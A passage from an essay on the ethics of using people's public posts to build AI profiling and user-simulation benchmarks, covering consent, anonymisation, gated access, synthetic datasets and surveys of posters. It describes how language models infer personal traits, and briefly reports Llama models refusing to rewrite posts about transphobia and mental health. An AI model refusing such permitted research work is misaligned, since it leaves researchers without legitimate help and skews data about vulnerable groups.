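These exceptions make the view more plausible but harder to apply, because researchers who skip consent often believe their work does good. Samaritans believed this about Radar. An exception would probably be defensible only if the research benefits the people in the data and answers a question that could not be answered by studying volunteers. Humanual would probably not meet the first condition, since its simulators are meant for general use.

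### What would count as permission

Individual opt-in fits this view best. Researchers would tell people which posts they wanted, what they planned to infer or imitate, and who would receive the results. They would then use only the histories of those who agreed. Contributors to the Community Archive opted in to having their posts collected, but on this view that consent would not automatically cover profiling.

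Specific consent is awkward when other teams reuse a dataset for new purposes. Norval and Henderson discuss several alternatives:

- Broad consent lets people agree once to a general kind of research, with ethics review of later studies. To satisfy this view, the agreement would have to mention profiling and imitation.
- Dynamic consent lets people approve new projects, change their preferences or withdraw at any time. Critics object that frequent requests become trivial and burdensome.
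- Contextual consent uses software to work out what people in a given setting usually accept, and asks individuals only when it cannot tell whether they follow the norm.

Norval and Henderson favour contextual consent for health research and planned to train a model to predict what people would share, and with whom. To predict whether people would let researchers analyse their data, the model would have to learn from people's data, and some of them may object to that as well. Norval and Henderson partly acknowledge this problem and, as an interim solution, would have the model suggest settings for each user to approve.

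Researchers could also ask a community for permission, through its moderators or a vote of its members. Nissenbaum's theory allows this because the person who authorises a flow of information need not be its subject, as when parents consent for children or judges issue warrants. A community's permission suits research on a forum as a whole. The moderators of r/changemyview, who objected to the secret experiment on their members, could reasonably decide whether researchers may study discussions there. Researchers would still have to ask a member before building a personal profile, because moderators could hardly consent to that on the member's behalf, particularly if the profile also used comments from other forums.

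## The view that safeguards can take the place of consent

Many teams that build these datasets hold neither view in full. They acknowledge that the people in their data never agreed to take part, and try to protect them instead. *BluePrint*, most of whose authors are at McGill University or Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, gives this reasoning openly. It notes that Bluesky users did not explicitly consent to research, then says, "It is therefore important to preserve their privacy."

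The view that safeguards can replace consent assumes that consent mainly protects people, so researchers who protect them in other ways have done most of what consent would do. This is reasonable if the worry is harm. Consent doesn't make anyone harder to identify, and a volunteer whose posting history leaks may be worse off than someone who never consented but whose history nobody can trace. But consent also lets people refuse for any reason. Most safeguards give posters no say, because researchers choose them. Removal on request does give posters a say, but only if they find out that they are in the data.

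### Protecting the Bluesky users

*BluePrint* is a dataset of public posts, likes and follows from March 2025, when Canada was preparing for a federal election. It contains 6.8 million actions by 236,331 users. About half are follows, and most of the rest are likes and posts. The dataset also counts 23 deletions of posts and 10,925 withdrawn likes as actions. A model reads a thread and predicts what one user did next, such as replying, liking or following.

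The most important safeguard is that models imitate groups rather than individuals. For each user, the team averaged numerical representations of the topic and style of all their posts. An algorithm then put users with similar averages into groups of at least ten. The team published versions with 2, 25, 100 and 1,000 groups. A model receives posts by members of one group and generates text that a member might write, so the release contains no persona of any one person. The researchers chose groups partly to avoid simulating identifiable people without their consent.

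Grouping does less to hide the people whose posts are in the data. The team published members' actual posts, whereas group averages alone would have made members hard to tell apart. It set the minimum of ten to avoid trivial groups, not to guarantee privacy. In the version with 1,000 groups, one group has 25 users and 61 posts in total, so a model that learned from it would be combining the posts of only a few people. The team also had to analyse every user's posts to sort users into groups, which is close to the profiling that some posters would object to. Its group labels include religion, conspiracy theories and left-leaning politics, although the researchers warn that a label describes a group's average topics and may not fit every member.

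The team used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, to replace personal details such as email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and web links with placeholders. They also replaced usernames. This stops readers from contacting people through details copied from the dataset. But the categories the team lists do not include personal names, employers or home towns. The rest of each post keeps its original wording, which a reader could type into a search engine. For this reason, the team behind the bipolar study published only paraphrases.

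Exact times can also identify people, because someone could match a post's timestamp against other records of Bluesky activity. The team therefore replaced the times with ranks, numbering the messages in each group from earliest to latest. Researchers can still study the order of events, but that order may also help someone trying to trace a user. In addition, a post about a televised debate reveals roughly when its author wrote it.

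The team replaced account identifiers with codes. Bluesky gives each account a permanent identifier called a DID, which the team combined with two other ingredients:

code = hash(DID, text of the thread, secret key)

A hash function turns its input into a string of characters from which nobody can feasibly recover the input. DIDs are public, so without the secret key anyone could calculate codes for every Bluesky account and look for matches. Because the input also includes the text of the thread, the same person gets a new code in each conversation. If a man argues about rents in one thread and mentions his diabetes in another, a neighbour who recognises him in the first cannot use his code to find the second.

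This protection has gaps too. Each like is a separate action, so a popular post probably appears in many threads, and its identical wording would show that several codes belong to one author. The researchers hold the key, so they can connect all of a person's threads. They write that their measures together substantially reduce the risk of re-identification, but they do not report trying to identify anyone, so readers have no figure for the remaining risk.

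### Tests that have to follow one person

The Bluesky team could change its codes from thread to thread because its tests don't require linking posts by the same author, but a test of how well a model tracks someone over time does. For *StreamProfileBench*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) followed 7,451 users of five Chinese platforms (Weibo, Xiaohongshu, Toutiao, Zhihu and Douban) for 30 days.

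The model receives each user's posts in small batches. After every batch, it rewrites its profile of the user and predicts which topic tags from a list the user will use next. The correct tags, which make up a quarter of the list, come from the user's later posts. The best of 14 models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, found 52% of the correct tags, while random guessing found 24%. Models were especially bad at noticing that a user had lost interest in a subject.

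Wang and colleagues gave each account one fixed code, because their test requires combining a user's posts from different batches. They calculated the code using a secret value, called a salt, so outsiders can't easily work out the account from the code. But anyone who recognises the author of one post can read everything else the dataset holds about that person. The main difficulty for the view that safeguards can replace consent is that a benchmark for modelling individuals usually has to keep each person's posts linked, and that link exposes them. Humanual also keeps its user IDs.

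The wording of posts raises the same conflict. Wang and colleagues removed ten kinds of personal detail, including phone numbers, bank card numbers, number plates and the user's own name. They left all other text unchanged so that models would lose no useful information, and they deliberately kept locations, schools and employers. They also selected people who were easy to describe, using a language model to score candidates on how well it could profile them. The model was told to give top marks for a sharp persona and a distinctive perspective. Such people are probably easier to recognise than most.

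The team had another model, DeepSeek-V3, read the posts to find the personal details. The team had already masked details in usernames, but the paper does not describe doing so in the posts before this step. An automatic search then caught phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers that the model had missed, and a manual spot check found no errors. These checks show that the listed details were gone, but not that nobody could recognise the author. The paper prints one real user's record as an example, with the self-description unchanged because it contained none of the ten kinds of detail.

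Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, handled release differently, by publishing their software and settings for other teams to run. They had collected 16 million comments from 112 Reddit forums related to well-being in cities, and profiled 301,429 users who had written at least ten comments across two or more forums. Releasing the software this way avoids putting another permanent copy of people's comments online, and a team that runs it later will not collect comments that people have since deleted.

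But each of these teams has its own collection and decides whether to switch on the anonymisation step. That step replaces usernames with codes and removes links and personal names. The software also records who replies to whom, which the step does not hide. Ghaffari and colleagues do not discuss consent.

| | BluePrint | StreamProfileBench | RedditPersona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | March 2025 | June to July 2025 | January 2022 to April 2026 |
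| Code for each account | New in every thread | Fixed | Fixed, if switched on |
| What other teams receive | Data, for research only | Data, for research only | Software |
| Removal | By form | On request | No procedure described |

The stronger protection in *BluePrint* limits what the dataset can test. Training on it made simulated posts much more convincing. People could tell them from real ones 56% of the time, compared with 72% for the best untrained model and 50% for guessing. But training hardly improved predictions of users' actions, raising the score from 0.33 to 0.35 at best on a scale from 0 to 1, possibly because the model is trained on posts from a whole group and so can't learn whom a particular user tends to like or follow.

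### What a removal request can achieve

Bluesky users can ask the *BluePrint* team to delete their data at any time by submitting their DID through a public form. After verifying the request, the team removes their data from the dataset and from the copy on Hugging Face. To find the data, the team uses the secret key to recalculate the person's code in each thread. Destroying the key would make the codes safer, but the team could no longer find people's data this way.

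Few people are likely to use the form. The paper describes no notice to users, and people who searched the dataset for their own username would find nothing, because the team has replaced it. They also could not easily guess that they are in a dataset about Canadian politics. The team selected posts containing any of about 150 words and account names linked to the election. Some of these, such as "may", "mark", "green" and "frank", refer to politicians or a party but are also ordinary English words, so a post saying that someone may watch a match tonight could be included. This is probably why the groups include basketball fans and people discussing Pokémon or the television series *Severance*.

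Even without writing to everyone, researchers could announce the collection on Bluesky while it was under way and set up a page where people could check whether their account was included. Many users would still miss the announcement, but others would get a chance to object. Without such notice, a low number of removal requests is weak evidence that posters don't mind.

Wang and colleagues promise to act on takedown requests from "identifiable users", which is odd because the dataset is supposed to identify nobody. To have their record removed, users would presumably have to show the researchers which one was theirs, and so reveal who they are.

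Copies that others have already downloaded are harder to deal with, because deleting a record from Hugging Face does not affect those copies or any models trained on them. *BluePrint* explains how data is deleted from the dataset and its public copy, but does not describe contacting people who have downloaded it. Builders could make recipients promise to delete records when told to, but they would need to know who the recipients were, and an open download may not give them that information.

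### Licences for research only

A research-only licence keeps out companies that respect it and gives the dataset's builders grounds to act against those that don't. It is much weaker against people who ignore it, because the builders can rarely see what happens to a file after someone downloads it. Posters are not parties to the licence, so they would probably have to rely on the builders to enforce it.

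Wang and colleagues forbid commercial profiling, targeted advertising, tracking of individuals and any attempt to re-identify them. Yet they describe user profiling as the foundation of personalised services such as recommendation systems. A company could use their published scores to choose a model for profiling its own customers without downloading any of the posts. The licence would not prevent this, because it restricts only the use of the 7,451 people's posts and not the use of knowledge gained from them.

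The licence for *BluePrint* limits it to research and prohibits unlawful or unethical uses. The team also withheld the models it trained. But a recipient could repeat the training, and the team's experiment suggests that the resulting posts would be hard to tell from real ones. The researchers acknowledge this potential for misuse, and argue that the dataset can also help people detect and counter election disinformation. The dataset could be used either way, and the licence depends on recipients to choose the better use.

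### Access on application

Researchers who study suicide and mental illness often decide case by case who may access their data. The University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* contains the posting histories of 11,129 people who had posted in r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts, and 11,129 who had not. The histories come from a 2015 archive of Reddit posts. Clinical experts and paid online workers rated the suicide risk of some of these people on a four-level scale from none to severe.

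The histories remain linked and include timestamps and post IDs. A post ID normally leads to the original post on Reddit, if it is still there. The safety of this dataset therefore depends much more on who holds it than on how well it hides people's identities.

The current access page, which is undated, sets these conditions:

- Applicants must prove that an ethics board or equivalent panel has reviewed and approved their project. A supervisor's approval is not enough for graduate students.
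- They apply to Philip Resnik, the lead investigator, using a set form.
- Three members of a committee of five volunteers review the application. Resnik is one of the five, and the others belong to the American Association of Suicidology or serve at its choice.

The university's ethics board had ruled the dataset exempt, under a category for existing data that is publicly available or does not identify people. The builders hold recipients to a stricter requirement than the board applied to the project. Lee, Son and colleagues at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea have a similar rule for their own sensitive dataset. Their board granted an exemption, but anyone who receives the data must get ethical approval. Someone outside the project therefore looks at each new use, though another board might also treat the posts as public data and ask few questions.

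Requiring researchers to apply for access also makes removal easier, because the builders know who has received the data and can tell them to delete a record. The Maryland dataset also partly addresses the worry that a benchmark has to stay fixed. For its second and current version, the team automatically removed identifying details from the text and dropped some faulty posts. Researchers can still compare scores if they state which version they used. However, the access page describes no way for Reddit users to have their own posts removed.

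Some organisers do not give out copies of the data. In 2021 CLPsych, a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology, ran a competition on tweets by people who had attempted suicide and by people who had not. Teams signed an agreement and then logged in to a secure system to analyse the tweets. This deals with the problem of downloaded copies better than a removal form can, because deleting a record from the system deletes it for everyone unless someone has copied it out.

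*Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition that used the Maryland data. Teams received posts by 125 people and had to find the passages that supported each person's risk rating. They signed an agreement, listed the members who would see the data and stated where they would store it. The organisers supplied the posts in a password-protected file and banned teams from sending any part of them to outside companies' language models. They also paraphrased the examples in their paper.

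The ban did not prevent useful work. Of the 23 teams that registered, 15 submitted results, using models on machines they controlled. About half of the submissions used models with seven billion parameters or fewer, and some teams ran theirs on consumer hardware. Humanual, *BluePrint* and StreamProfileBench all put users' words through commercial models, which the ban would have forbidden. But the researchers on those projects also wanted to compare commercial models or use them as judges, which is impossible under the ban unless a provider lets researchers run its model somewhere they control.

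Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task*, kept the ban for a different collection of Reddit posts and also forbade teams to pass the posts on, explaining that the content was sensitive even though it was public. Their competition needed linked histories because teams had to summarise how a person's state of mind changed over time. The competition shows that a test can follow individuals over time without releasing their posts openly. But it used only 40 histories, mainly because clinical labelling takes a long time. A committee or a signed agreement might also be harder to manage for a benchmark that thousands of people want to use.

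Conditions of this kind remain common in mental health research. In its 2026 *Call for Participation*, CLPsych asked every team and each of its members to register. CLEF eRisk, which runs a competition on predicting risks from online data, required a user agreement in its own 2026 *Call for Participation*. Lancaster University shares its *BPD and Behaviour Reddit Dataset* (2024) only on request, for non-commercial research, with people who sign an agreement.

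These controls let researchers, boards and committees choose who sees the histories, but give the people in the data no choice. They may even leave those people knowing less than an open release would, because they cannot inspect the data. Chim and colleagues thanked the anonymous Reddit users in their acknowledgements, but a user would learn of this only by coming across the paper.

A committee also controls only its own copy of the posts, and anyone can make another from the public forum. Daffodil International University's *Suicidal Ideation Detection Reddit Dataset*, listed in a general data repository, contains 15,477 posts collected in 2023 from r/SuicideWatch and three forums on other subjects. Its makers labelled every r/SuicideWatch post as suicidal. Some of those labels are probably wrong, because experts who read the posts of 245 r/SuicideWatch users for the earlier Maryland dataset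 judged 36 of the users to be at no risk.

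## The view that only volunteers or invented people should be used

Some researchers test models on volunteers or invented people instead of using the posting histories of people they haven't asked. The disputes over public posts, consent and safeguards all assume that researchers need those histories. If the alternatives work well enough, researchers can no longer use the difficulty of asking thousands of account holders to justify going without consent.

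Researchers who use only volunteers or invented people usually present this as a choice for one project, not a rule for everyone. *AgentStealth* (2025), a paper on training a model to anonymise text, used only invented comments and so avoided "the ethical and legal complexities associated with real user data". In *Beyond PII* (2025), volunteers judged what a language model could infer from short texts. The texts came from invented people because collecting real conversations together with their authors' traits would have raised its own privacy concerns.

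Another argument for using invented people is that other teams can check the results. Researchers who label real accounts often keep the data private, as with PersonalReddit, but they can publish an invented dataset in full, quote from it and send it to any company's model.

### Inventing 300 Reddit users

Both teams used SynthPAI, a set of 7,823 comments by 300 invented Reddit users. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, describe how they built it at ETH Zurich:

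1. Profiles. OpenAI's GPT-4 invented the people, using a few handwritten examples as a guide. Each has an age, sex, income level, home, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. GPT-4 also described how such a person would probably write, and the researchers checked the profiles by hand.
2. Threads. A model wrote 103 opening posts on the kinds of topic that lead Reddit users to reveal things about themselves. For each profile, a model acting as that person decided whether to join the discussion.
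3. Comments. Over several rounds, a program picked at random who would comment and which earlier comment they would answer, favouring conversations they had already joined. The instructions were to reflect the profile strongly without stating any trait outright. Because models tend to agree with everyone, the researchers added an option to disagree.
4. Labels. GPT-4 marked which traits a reader could infer from each comment. The researchers then reviewed every comment by hand, corrected the marks and rated each inference from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). They kept a trait label for a profile only if it matched what the profile said, which left 1,110.

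The profile provides the correct answer, so nobody has to rely on a stranger's guess. But the final filter also removes cases in which the comments give a false impression. Before the researchers applied it, the human labels matched the profiles only 83% of the time. Real people's comments also give false impressions, so a test without such cases cannot measure how often a model would misdescribe them.

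To test whether the invented comments seemed real, the researchers showed 40 people a mixture of 500 invented comments and 500 from Reddit, one at a time. The participants were right 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 79% of the invented comments and 83% of the real ones to be written by humans. However, half the comments in SynthPAI are no longer than 69 characters, so participants often had little text to judge. The test also does not show that an invented user's comments, taken together, read like one person's history.

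The researchers then used the invented people to repeat, with 18 models, an experiment that some of them had run on PersonalReddit. Accuracy was about 10% lower than on PersonalReddit, but the models ranked in the same order, with GPT-4 first at 76%. Larger models again outperformed smaller ones in the same family. Commercial anonymising software again failed to stop the models from inferring personal details, and GPT-4 could still infer a person's location about half the time.

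Results for individual traits matched less closely. On the invented users, GPT-4 scored 12 points lower than on real accounts for relationship status and 5 points higher for education. Yukhymenko and colleagues think real people were often easier to profile because they sometimes state their age or income outright, which the invented users were told not to do.

### Newer models and longer histories

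Later results mostly support the finding about models. In *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025), accuracy on SynthPAI rose from 69% with a small Llama 3 model to 84% with a large one. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on all eight traits with the same simple prompt.

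Du and colleagues also tested their profiling system, AutoProfiler, with six models on both SynthPAI and real Twitter accounts. On SynthPAI, its average score across the eight traits was highest with GPT-5, followed by GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5, Qwen 2 and Llama 3. The order was the same on verified Twitter accounts, except that Gemini scored one point higher than Claude. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 graded the answers about verified accounts, and some of the material may have been in GPT-5's training data. GPT-5 already averaged about 90% on SynthPAI, so the dataset may be too easy to show differences between the strongest models of late 2026.

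Findings about profiling methods carry over less well from invented people to real ones. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) compared three methods in *GraphProfiler*, all using GPT-4o. Direct prompting gives the model the whole history at once, AutoProfiler works through it in batches, and GraphProfiler first turns it into a network of linked facts. On SynthPAI, direct prompting scored 88.7%, AutoProfiler 88.3% and GraphProfiler 86.7%. On PANDORA, which contains real Reddit histories, they scored 92.1%, 57.0% and 84.6% respectively.

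Much of that gap came from failed runs, since AutoProfiler finished profiling only 144 of the 208 real users. Among the 143 users that every method could handle, direct prompting still scored 94.8%, compared with 82.2% for AutoProfiler and 85.3% for GraphProfiler. The PANDORA test covered only age and sex, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those from SynthPAI. Still, a team that relied on SynthPAI would have thought the three methods almost equally good.

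Length is probably one reason. Du and colleagues counted about 26 comments of 19 words each per invented user, or roughly 500 words. The very active Reddit users whose comments they collected wrote about 857 comments of 42 words each, or roughly 36,000 words. The difference matters less for a benchmark with short histories, such as Humanual.

Some researchers confirm their results from invented people by testing on real ones. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) collected and labelled new Reddit comments to check a method for protecting text. The method also worked on these comments, cutting the accuracy of open models to below 5%. This is good evidence that invented people are useful for a first test.

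Researchers trust SynthPAI largely because its results resemble those from PersonalReddit, whose members were not volunteers. This is a difficulty for the strict view, because nobody could have made that comparison if everyone had followed the view from the start. Defenders of the view can answer that volunteers' histories would have served the same purpose, and could do so for future datasets.

### Invented people based on real ones

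Some synthetic datasets begin with real posts. For *Protecting Vulnerable Voices* (2025), Jangra, De and colleagues at the University of Surrey wanted data for software that warns people when they reveal personal details. They collected posts by 400 of the most active members of r/lgbt, a Reddit support community. Two annotators read a sample of 3,264 posts and found personal details in 1,183. The team then used three small language models to rewrite those posts, changing details such as age, place and employer but keeping the tone.

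The rewritten posts were convincing to readers and hard to trace. When 100 people tried to pick out the human post from sets of two, three or four, they did not do significantly better than chance. The researchers also searched Google for each rewritten post and discarded 50 of the 2,938 because they were too similar to something on Reddit.

The rewriting distorted the data, though. Posts rewritten by Llama 3 mentioned gender, sexuality and family less often than the originals, and age more often. Both Llama models refused to rewrite some posts about subjects such as transphobia and mental health, even after three attempts, while the other model, Zephyr, did not refuse. A dataset made with a more cautious model could therefore lack posts about the experiences that most need protection.

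In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) created 50 fictional social media users with 1,569 images to test whether models can combine clues such as a delivery screenshot and a station on someone's way home. To make the clues realistic, they first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle platform. They found these accounts by searching for risky kinds of post, not by recruiting volunteers. Annotators turned what they saw into general patterns, and a model generated fictional users to fit them. The published dataset contains no real posts, images or usernames.

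These methods protect people when the data is released, but by then strangers have already searched their posts for private details. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026), which starts from Reddit posts about poverty, tests whether an attacker could tell which real posts the researchers had used. Passing such a test would satisfy someone who cares mainly about exposure, but not someone who thinks the researchers should have asked before collecting anything. Rewriting posts one at a time also breaks up the histories, so researchers cannot use the r/lgbt data to test what a model learns from many posts by one person.

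SynthPAI comes much closer to using nobody's data, but GPT-4 was trained on text by real people and may have picked up their prejudices. GPT-4 invented the profiles, chose how each person would write, and then guessed their traits better than the other models tested. If it associates a certain way of writing with plumbers, it may write an invented plumber's comments that way and later guess the person's job from them. Any model with the same stereotype would score well, even if real plumbers don't write that way.

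The results are somewhat reassuring because GPT-4 also ranked first on real accounts, and the invented people were harder to profile overall, whereas shared stereotypes should have made them easier. But an average can hide distortions in particular traits or groups. Checking the comments against the profiles cannot reveal these distortions, because the same model wrote both.

Invented people are a poor substitute for real ones in testing user simulation. An invented person has no real next comment to predict, so a high score shows only that one model's writing resembles another's. A related problem arose in Humanual, where results from invented commenters did not carry over to real ones.

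### What volunteers have agreed to

For the profiling audit in *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) emailed first authors from a recent computer science conference, and 30 consented. An AI agent received each person's name and employer and searched the web for everything else. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, compared with about 15 for human experts. Reviewers judged 93% of the agent's facts correct.

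The researchers chose academics because their careers leave long public records that are easy to check, and they describe this as a worst case. The study shows what an agent can find out about a visible person whose name it knows, but it provides much less evidence about what an agent could find out about someone who comments under a pseudonym.

For *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues recruited 19 X users through an open call. Four models each wrote five posts in each volunteer's style, and the volunteers rated how likely they would be to write them. They also rated two of their own real posts as an attention check, which seven failed, leaving 12. All agreed to let the team publish the volunteers' real posts and the imitations, and each volunteer received a $15 gift card.

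The 12 participants said they would probably or definitely have written 44 of Gemini's 60 posts, 44 of Llama's, 41 of GPT-4o's and 39 of DeepSeek's. These differences are small enough to be chance. DeepSeek came last, although its posts had been the closest in meaning to users' real posts in the team's larger automatic test, which used 383 verified accounts from an existing dataset. Similarity can be measured automatically for any number of accounts, but finding out whether a post sounds like something a person would write requires asking that person.

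Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, asked students on an online master's course at Georgia Tech to complete a 44-question personality inventory. With the students' consent, they paired 226 students' answers with the introductions those students had posted on the course forum. Models then classified each student as high or low on five traits, based on the introduction. Only extraversion showed a detectable link in most of the tests, and the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.23 in one typical test, where 1 would be perfect.

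This would be hard to discover with invented people, because a model told to play an extravert would probably make it obvious. The students' own answers are also a better standard than a stranger's guess. People know their own age, income and politics, whereas two strangers can agree about these and both be wrong. The advantage is smaller for personality, because people may flatter themselves in a questionnaire. Even so, Harbison and Goel cite earlier work in which models agreed less with people's self-descriptions than with other people's ratings of them. A benchmark that relies on strangers' labels may therefore reward a model for judging people as strangers do.

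The paid workers in the user study by Wu and colleagues explained their own replies. Researchers could also use such explanations to check whether a judge model correctly infers people's beliefs and emotions, which they cannot do with comments by people they never contact.

### Larger samples and donated histories

Small samples make scores imprecise. If a model guesses a trait correctly for a proportion *p* of *n* people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

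1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Tests on invented people can also have small samples. *AccretionLink* (2026) kept the 261 SynthPAI profiles with at least eight distinct comments, then used 52 for the test and the rest for training and calibration. A score of 75% on 52 people has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 1,800 people, though fewer may be enough to compare two models on the same people.

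Samples of that size exist for some kinds of writing. Harbison and Goel also used 2,468 essays by people who wrote whatever came to mind for a fixed time and completed a personality questionnaire. All five traits were linked to the text, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.22. But the essays are single pieces written for research, so researchers cannot use them to test what years of forum comments reveal. For user simulation, another alternative is to reuse answers released from earlier studies. *PrivacySIM* (2026) uses answers from five such user studies to test whether a model can predict how someone would respond to questions about sharing data.

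Donated histories would fit the purpose better. The opt-in Community Archive suggests that enough people might take part. Researchers could ask donors for their existing posts, a completed questionnaire and explicit permission to profile or imitate them. Donors would have written the posts before hearing of the study, so it could not have influenced what they wrote, although they might remove embarrassing posts before handing them over. None of the datasets described here has both long histories and the writers' own answers for thousands of people.

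Even if researchers used only donated posts, those posts would mention other people who have not consented. Donors would also still need protection, since researchers have re-identified some people who volunteered for interviews. People who agree are probably less private than people who refuse. The X volunteers let researchers publish their posts, and the 30 academics had unusually visible careers. Someone who carefully hides their job and home town would be less likely to join such a study and harder to profile, so results from volunteers may exaggerate what models can infer about cautious people.

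| Research question | Invented people | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is best at guessing traits? | Yes, judging by the comparisons so far | Yes, with a large enough sample |
| Which method copes best with years of comments? | Not with histories as short as SynthPAI's | Yes, if they donate full histories |
| Does a method for protecting text work? | Useful as a first test | Useful for confirming the result |
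| How often does a model misjudge real people? | No | Yes, for people like those who took part |
| Does an imitation sound like the person? | No | Yes, and they are the best judges |
| How much do ordinary posters reveal? | No | Only if researchers can correct for who refuses |

The hardest question for the view that only volunteers or invented people should be used is whether cautious posting protects people from profiling, because the answer depends partly on people who would never volunteer. Researchers could leave the question open, but then cautious posters would have little reliable evidence either way.

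## What people who post expect and accept

The argument for using public posts without asking is weaker if most of the people who wrote them don't know that researchers collect posts, or would object if they knew. Their views matter to anyone who judges a practice partly by people's expectations, as in the theory of contextual integrity. But those views cannot settle the ethical question alone, because people can object to something harmless or accept something that harms them.

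### Surveys of Twitter and Reddit users

Later studies build on a survey of Twitter users that two researchers ran in July 2016 and published in 2018. The survey asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk how they felt about academics studying tweets. Among the 268 respondents who mainly used public accounts, 61% had not known that researchers did this. About 43% thought researchers were not allowed to use a tweet without permission, mostly because they believed it would break researchers' own ethical rules. 65% said researchers should need permission.

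If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53% of these respondents would agree and only 14% would refuse outright, while the rest said it would depend. People who want to be asked, then, would not necessarily refuse. They were more wary of sharing larger amounts of data: 27% felt uncomfortable about a study using one of their tweets, compared with 49% for their entire Twitter history, which is closer to what a user-modelling benchmark needs.

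The sample may be unusually relaxed about research, since people on Mechanical Turk often take part in studies for pay. But the researchers told respondents early on that people whose tweets are used in studies usually never find out, which may have prompted some objections. The survey also predates modern language models, and its examples of research included predicting the stock market but not imitating the respondent.

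In *When research is the context* (2023), Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak gave more specific scenarios to 403 American Reddit users, and similar ones to users of Instagram and dating apps. Each person read 35 short descriptions of someone collecting their data. The descriptions differed in who was collecting it, what they took, why they wanted it and whether they told the user. Respondents rated each one from 0 to 100 for how concerning and how appropriate it was.

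Collecting a full Reddit comment history scored 63.7 for concern, compared with 60.7 for posts from throwaway accounts, which people often create to discuss sensitive subjects. Among the purposes, predicting someone's sexuality worried people most, at 66.7, compared with 61.9 for predicting their future earnings and 58.5 for combating online harassment. Consent had the largest effect. Compared with telling people afterwards, asking beforehand lowered concern by about 5.5 points, and never telling them raised it by about 4.5. Reddit users found computer scientists, who build many of these benchmarks, about as concerning as advertisers, but were more at ease with psychologists.

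These are small differences on a 100-point scale, and individual ratings varied far more than the averages. Concern was not the same as disapproval, since the average scenario scored 62 for concern and 57 for appropriateness. The respondents came from paid survey panels and rated hypothetical studies, so the results are better evidence of what makes a use more or less worrying than of how many people would object to a real study.

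### Judging one's own posts

In *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data*, Norval and Henderson (2019) made the question less abstract by asking people about their own Facebook content. They recruited 100 British adults who used social media for health purposes, and 67 completed the study. Each participant saw up to 100 items from their profile, such as photos, page likes and check-ins, and decided whether it would be appropriate to share each one with an imagined audience of researchers, clinicians, support group members or the general public.

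Facebook supplied privacy settings only for photo albums and notes, and 15% of those were public. When participants imagined sharing these public items with researchers, they judged 36% unsuitable. This is direct evidence against treating a public setting as permission, though participants approved nearly two thirds of the items.

Participants did not always withhold items for privacy reasons. Across everything they withheld from researchers, public or not, they gave "It is uninteresting" as a reason about a third of the time. They said an item was personal about equally often, and objected to researchers as the audience in 22% of cases. Some refusals might therefore disappear if researchers explained why they find dull material useful.

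The sample was also narrow. All the participants used social media for health purposes, 87% were women, and people who dislike being studied had probably stayed away. Norval and Henderson asked 50 medical support groups on Facebook to pass on their invitation. Nine agreed, six refused and the rest did not reply. Some that refused wanted to protect their members or said the group was not there for research.

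People also differed widely in what they would share. A sample of someone's earlier answers improved predictions of their other answers far more than the type of item, the audience and the person's background did. Such differences make it hard to replace individual consent with a general norm. The researchers trained a model to predict these decisions and set it to favor withholding. For 12 people whose answers were not used in training, it withheld 97% of the items they wanted withheld, but also two thirds of those they would have shared.

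### Reactions to a model's inferences

None of these studies showed people what a model could work out about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026) did, but with private ChatGPT conversations instead of public posts. Eighteen regular users uploaded their chat histories to a tool that inferred things they had never stated, such as that one woman might be socially isolated. Participants rated 215 of these inferences. They chose about half themselves, and the tool added those it flagged as most sensitive.

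Participants' average comfort with the inferences was 4 out of 5, and they felt more curious than upset, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that they found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those they found intrusive but expected. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered wrong and 15 that they considered accurate. The accurate ones often concerned emotional matters, identity or unpublished work.

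Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.8 for the company running the chatbot, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside services that would act on the information. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company and got something in return. Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about researchers. Like advertisers and outside services, benchmark builders have never dealt with the people they profile, but they are not trying to sell those people anything.

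The study probably overstates how favourably people react. Its participants were comfortable enough with AI to hand over their chat histories, and the researchers saw an inference only if the participant chose to share it. People whose posts are used in a benchmark don't get to review the inferences first or choose whether researchers see them.

*The Neighborhood* (Yu, Simón and Wilson, 2026) came closer to public posting but did not use real posting histories. Its 262 paid participants believed they were trying out a new platform, and spent at least five minutes on a simulated social network where every other user was a bot. Afterwards, the researchers explained that GPT-4o could infer traits from what they had just done, and offered each of them a report.

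Forty-four people, about one in six, declined, although declining would not have excluded them from the study. Some people evidently turn down profiling when they can, even if it covers a few minutes of activity and nobody will share the result without their permission. Others may just have wanted to finish sooner.

Some of those who accepted were impressed by correct guesses and some were "freaked out". Overall, 57% of participants expected to think more carefully about what they do online, but the researchers did not check whether anyone did. Some participants had given false details about themselves, so they knew part of the profile would be wrong.

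Before the study, Yu and colleagues tried GPT-4o on 100 posts by real Reddit users from an existing dataset. They describe how they asked their participants for consent, but don't say whether anyone asked those Reddit users.

### One million Bluesky posts

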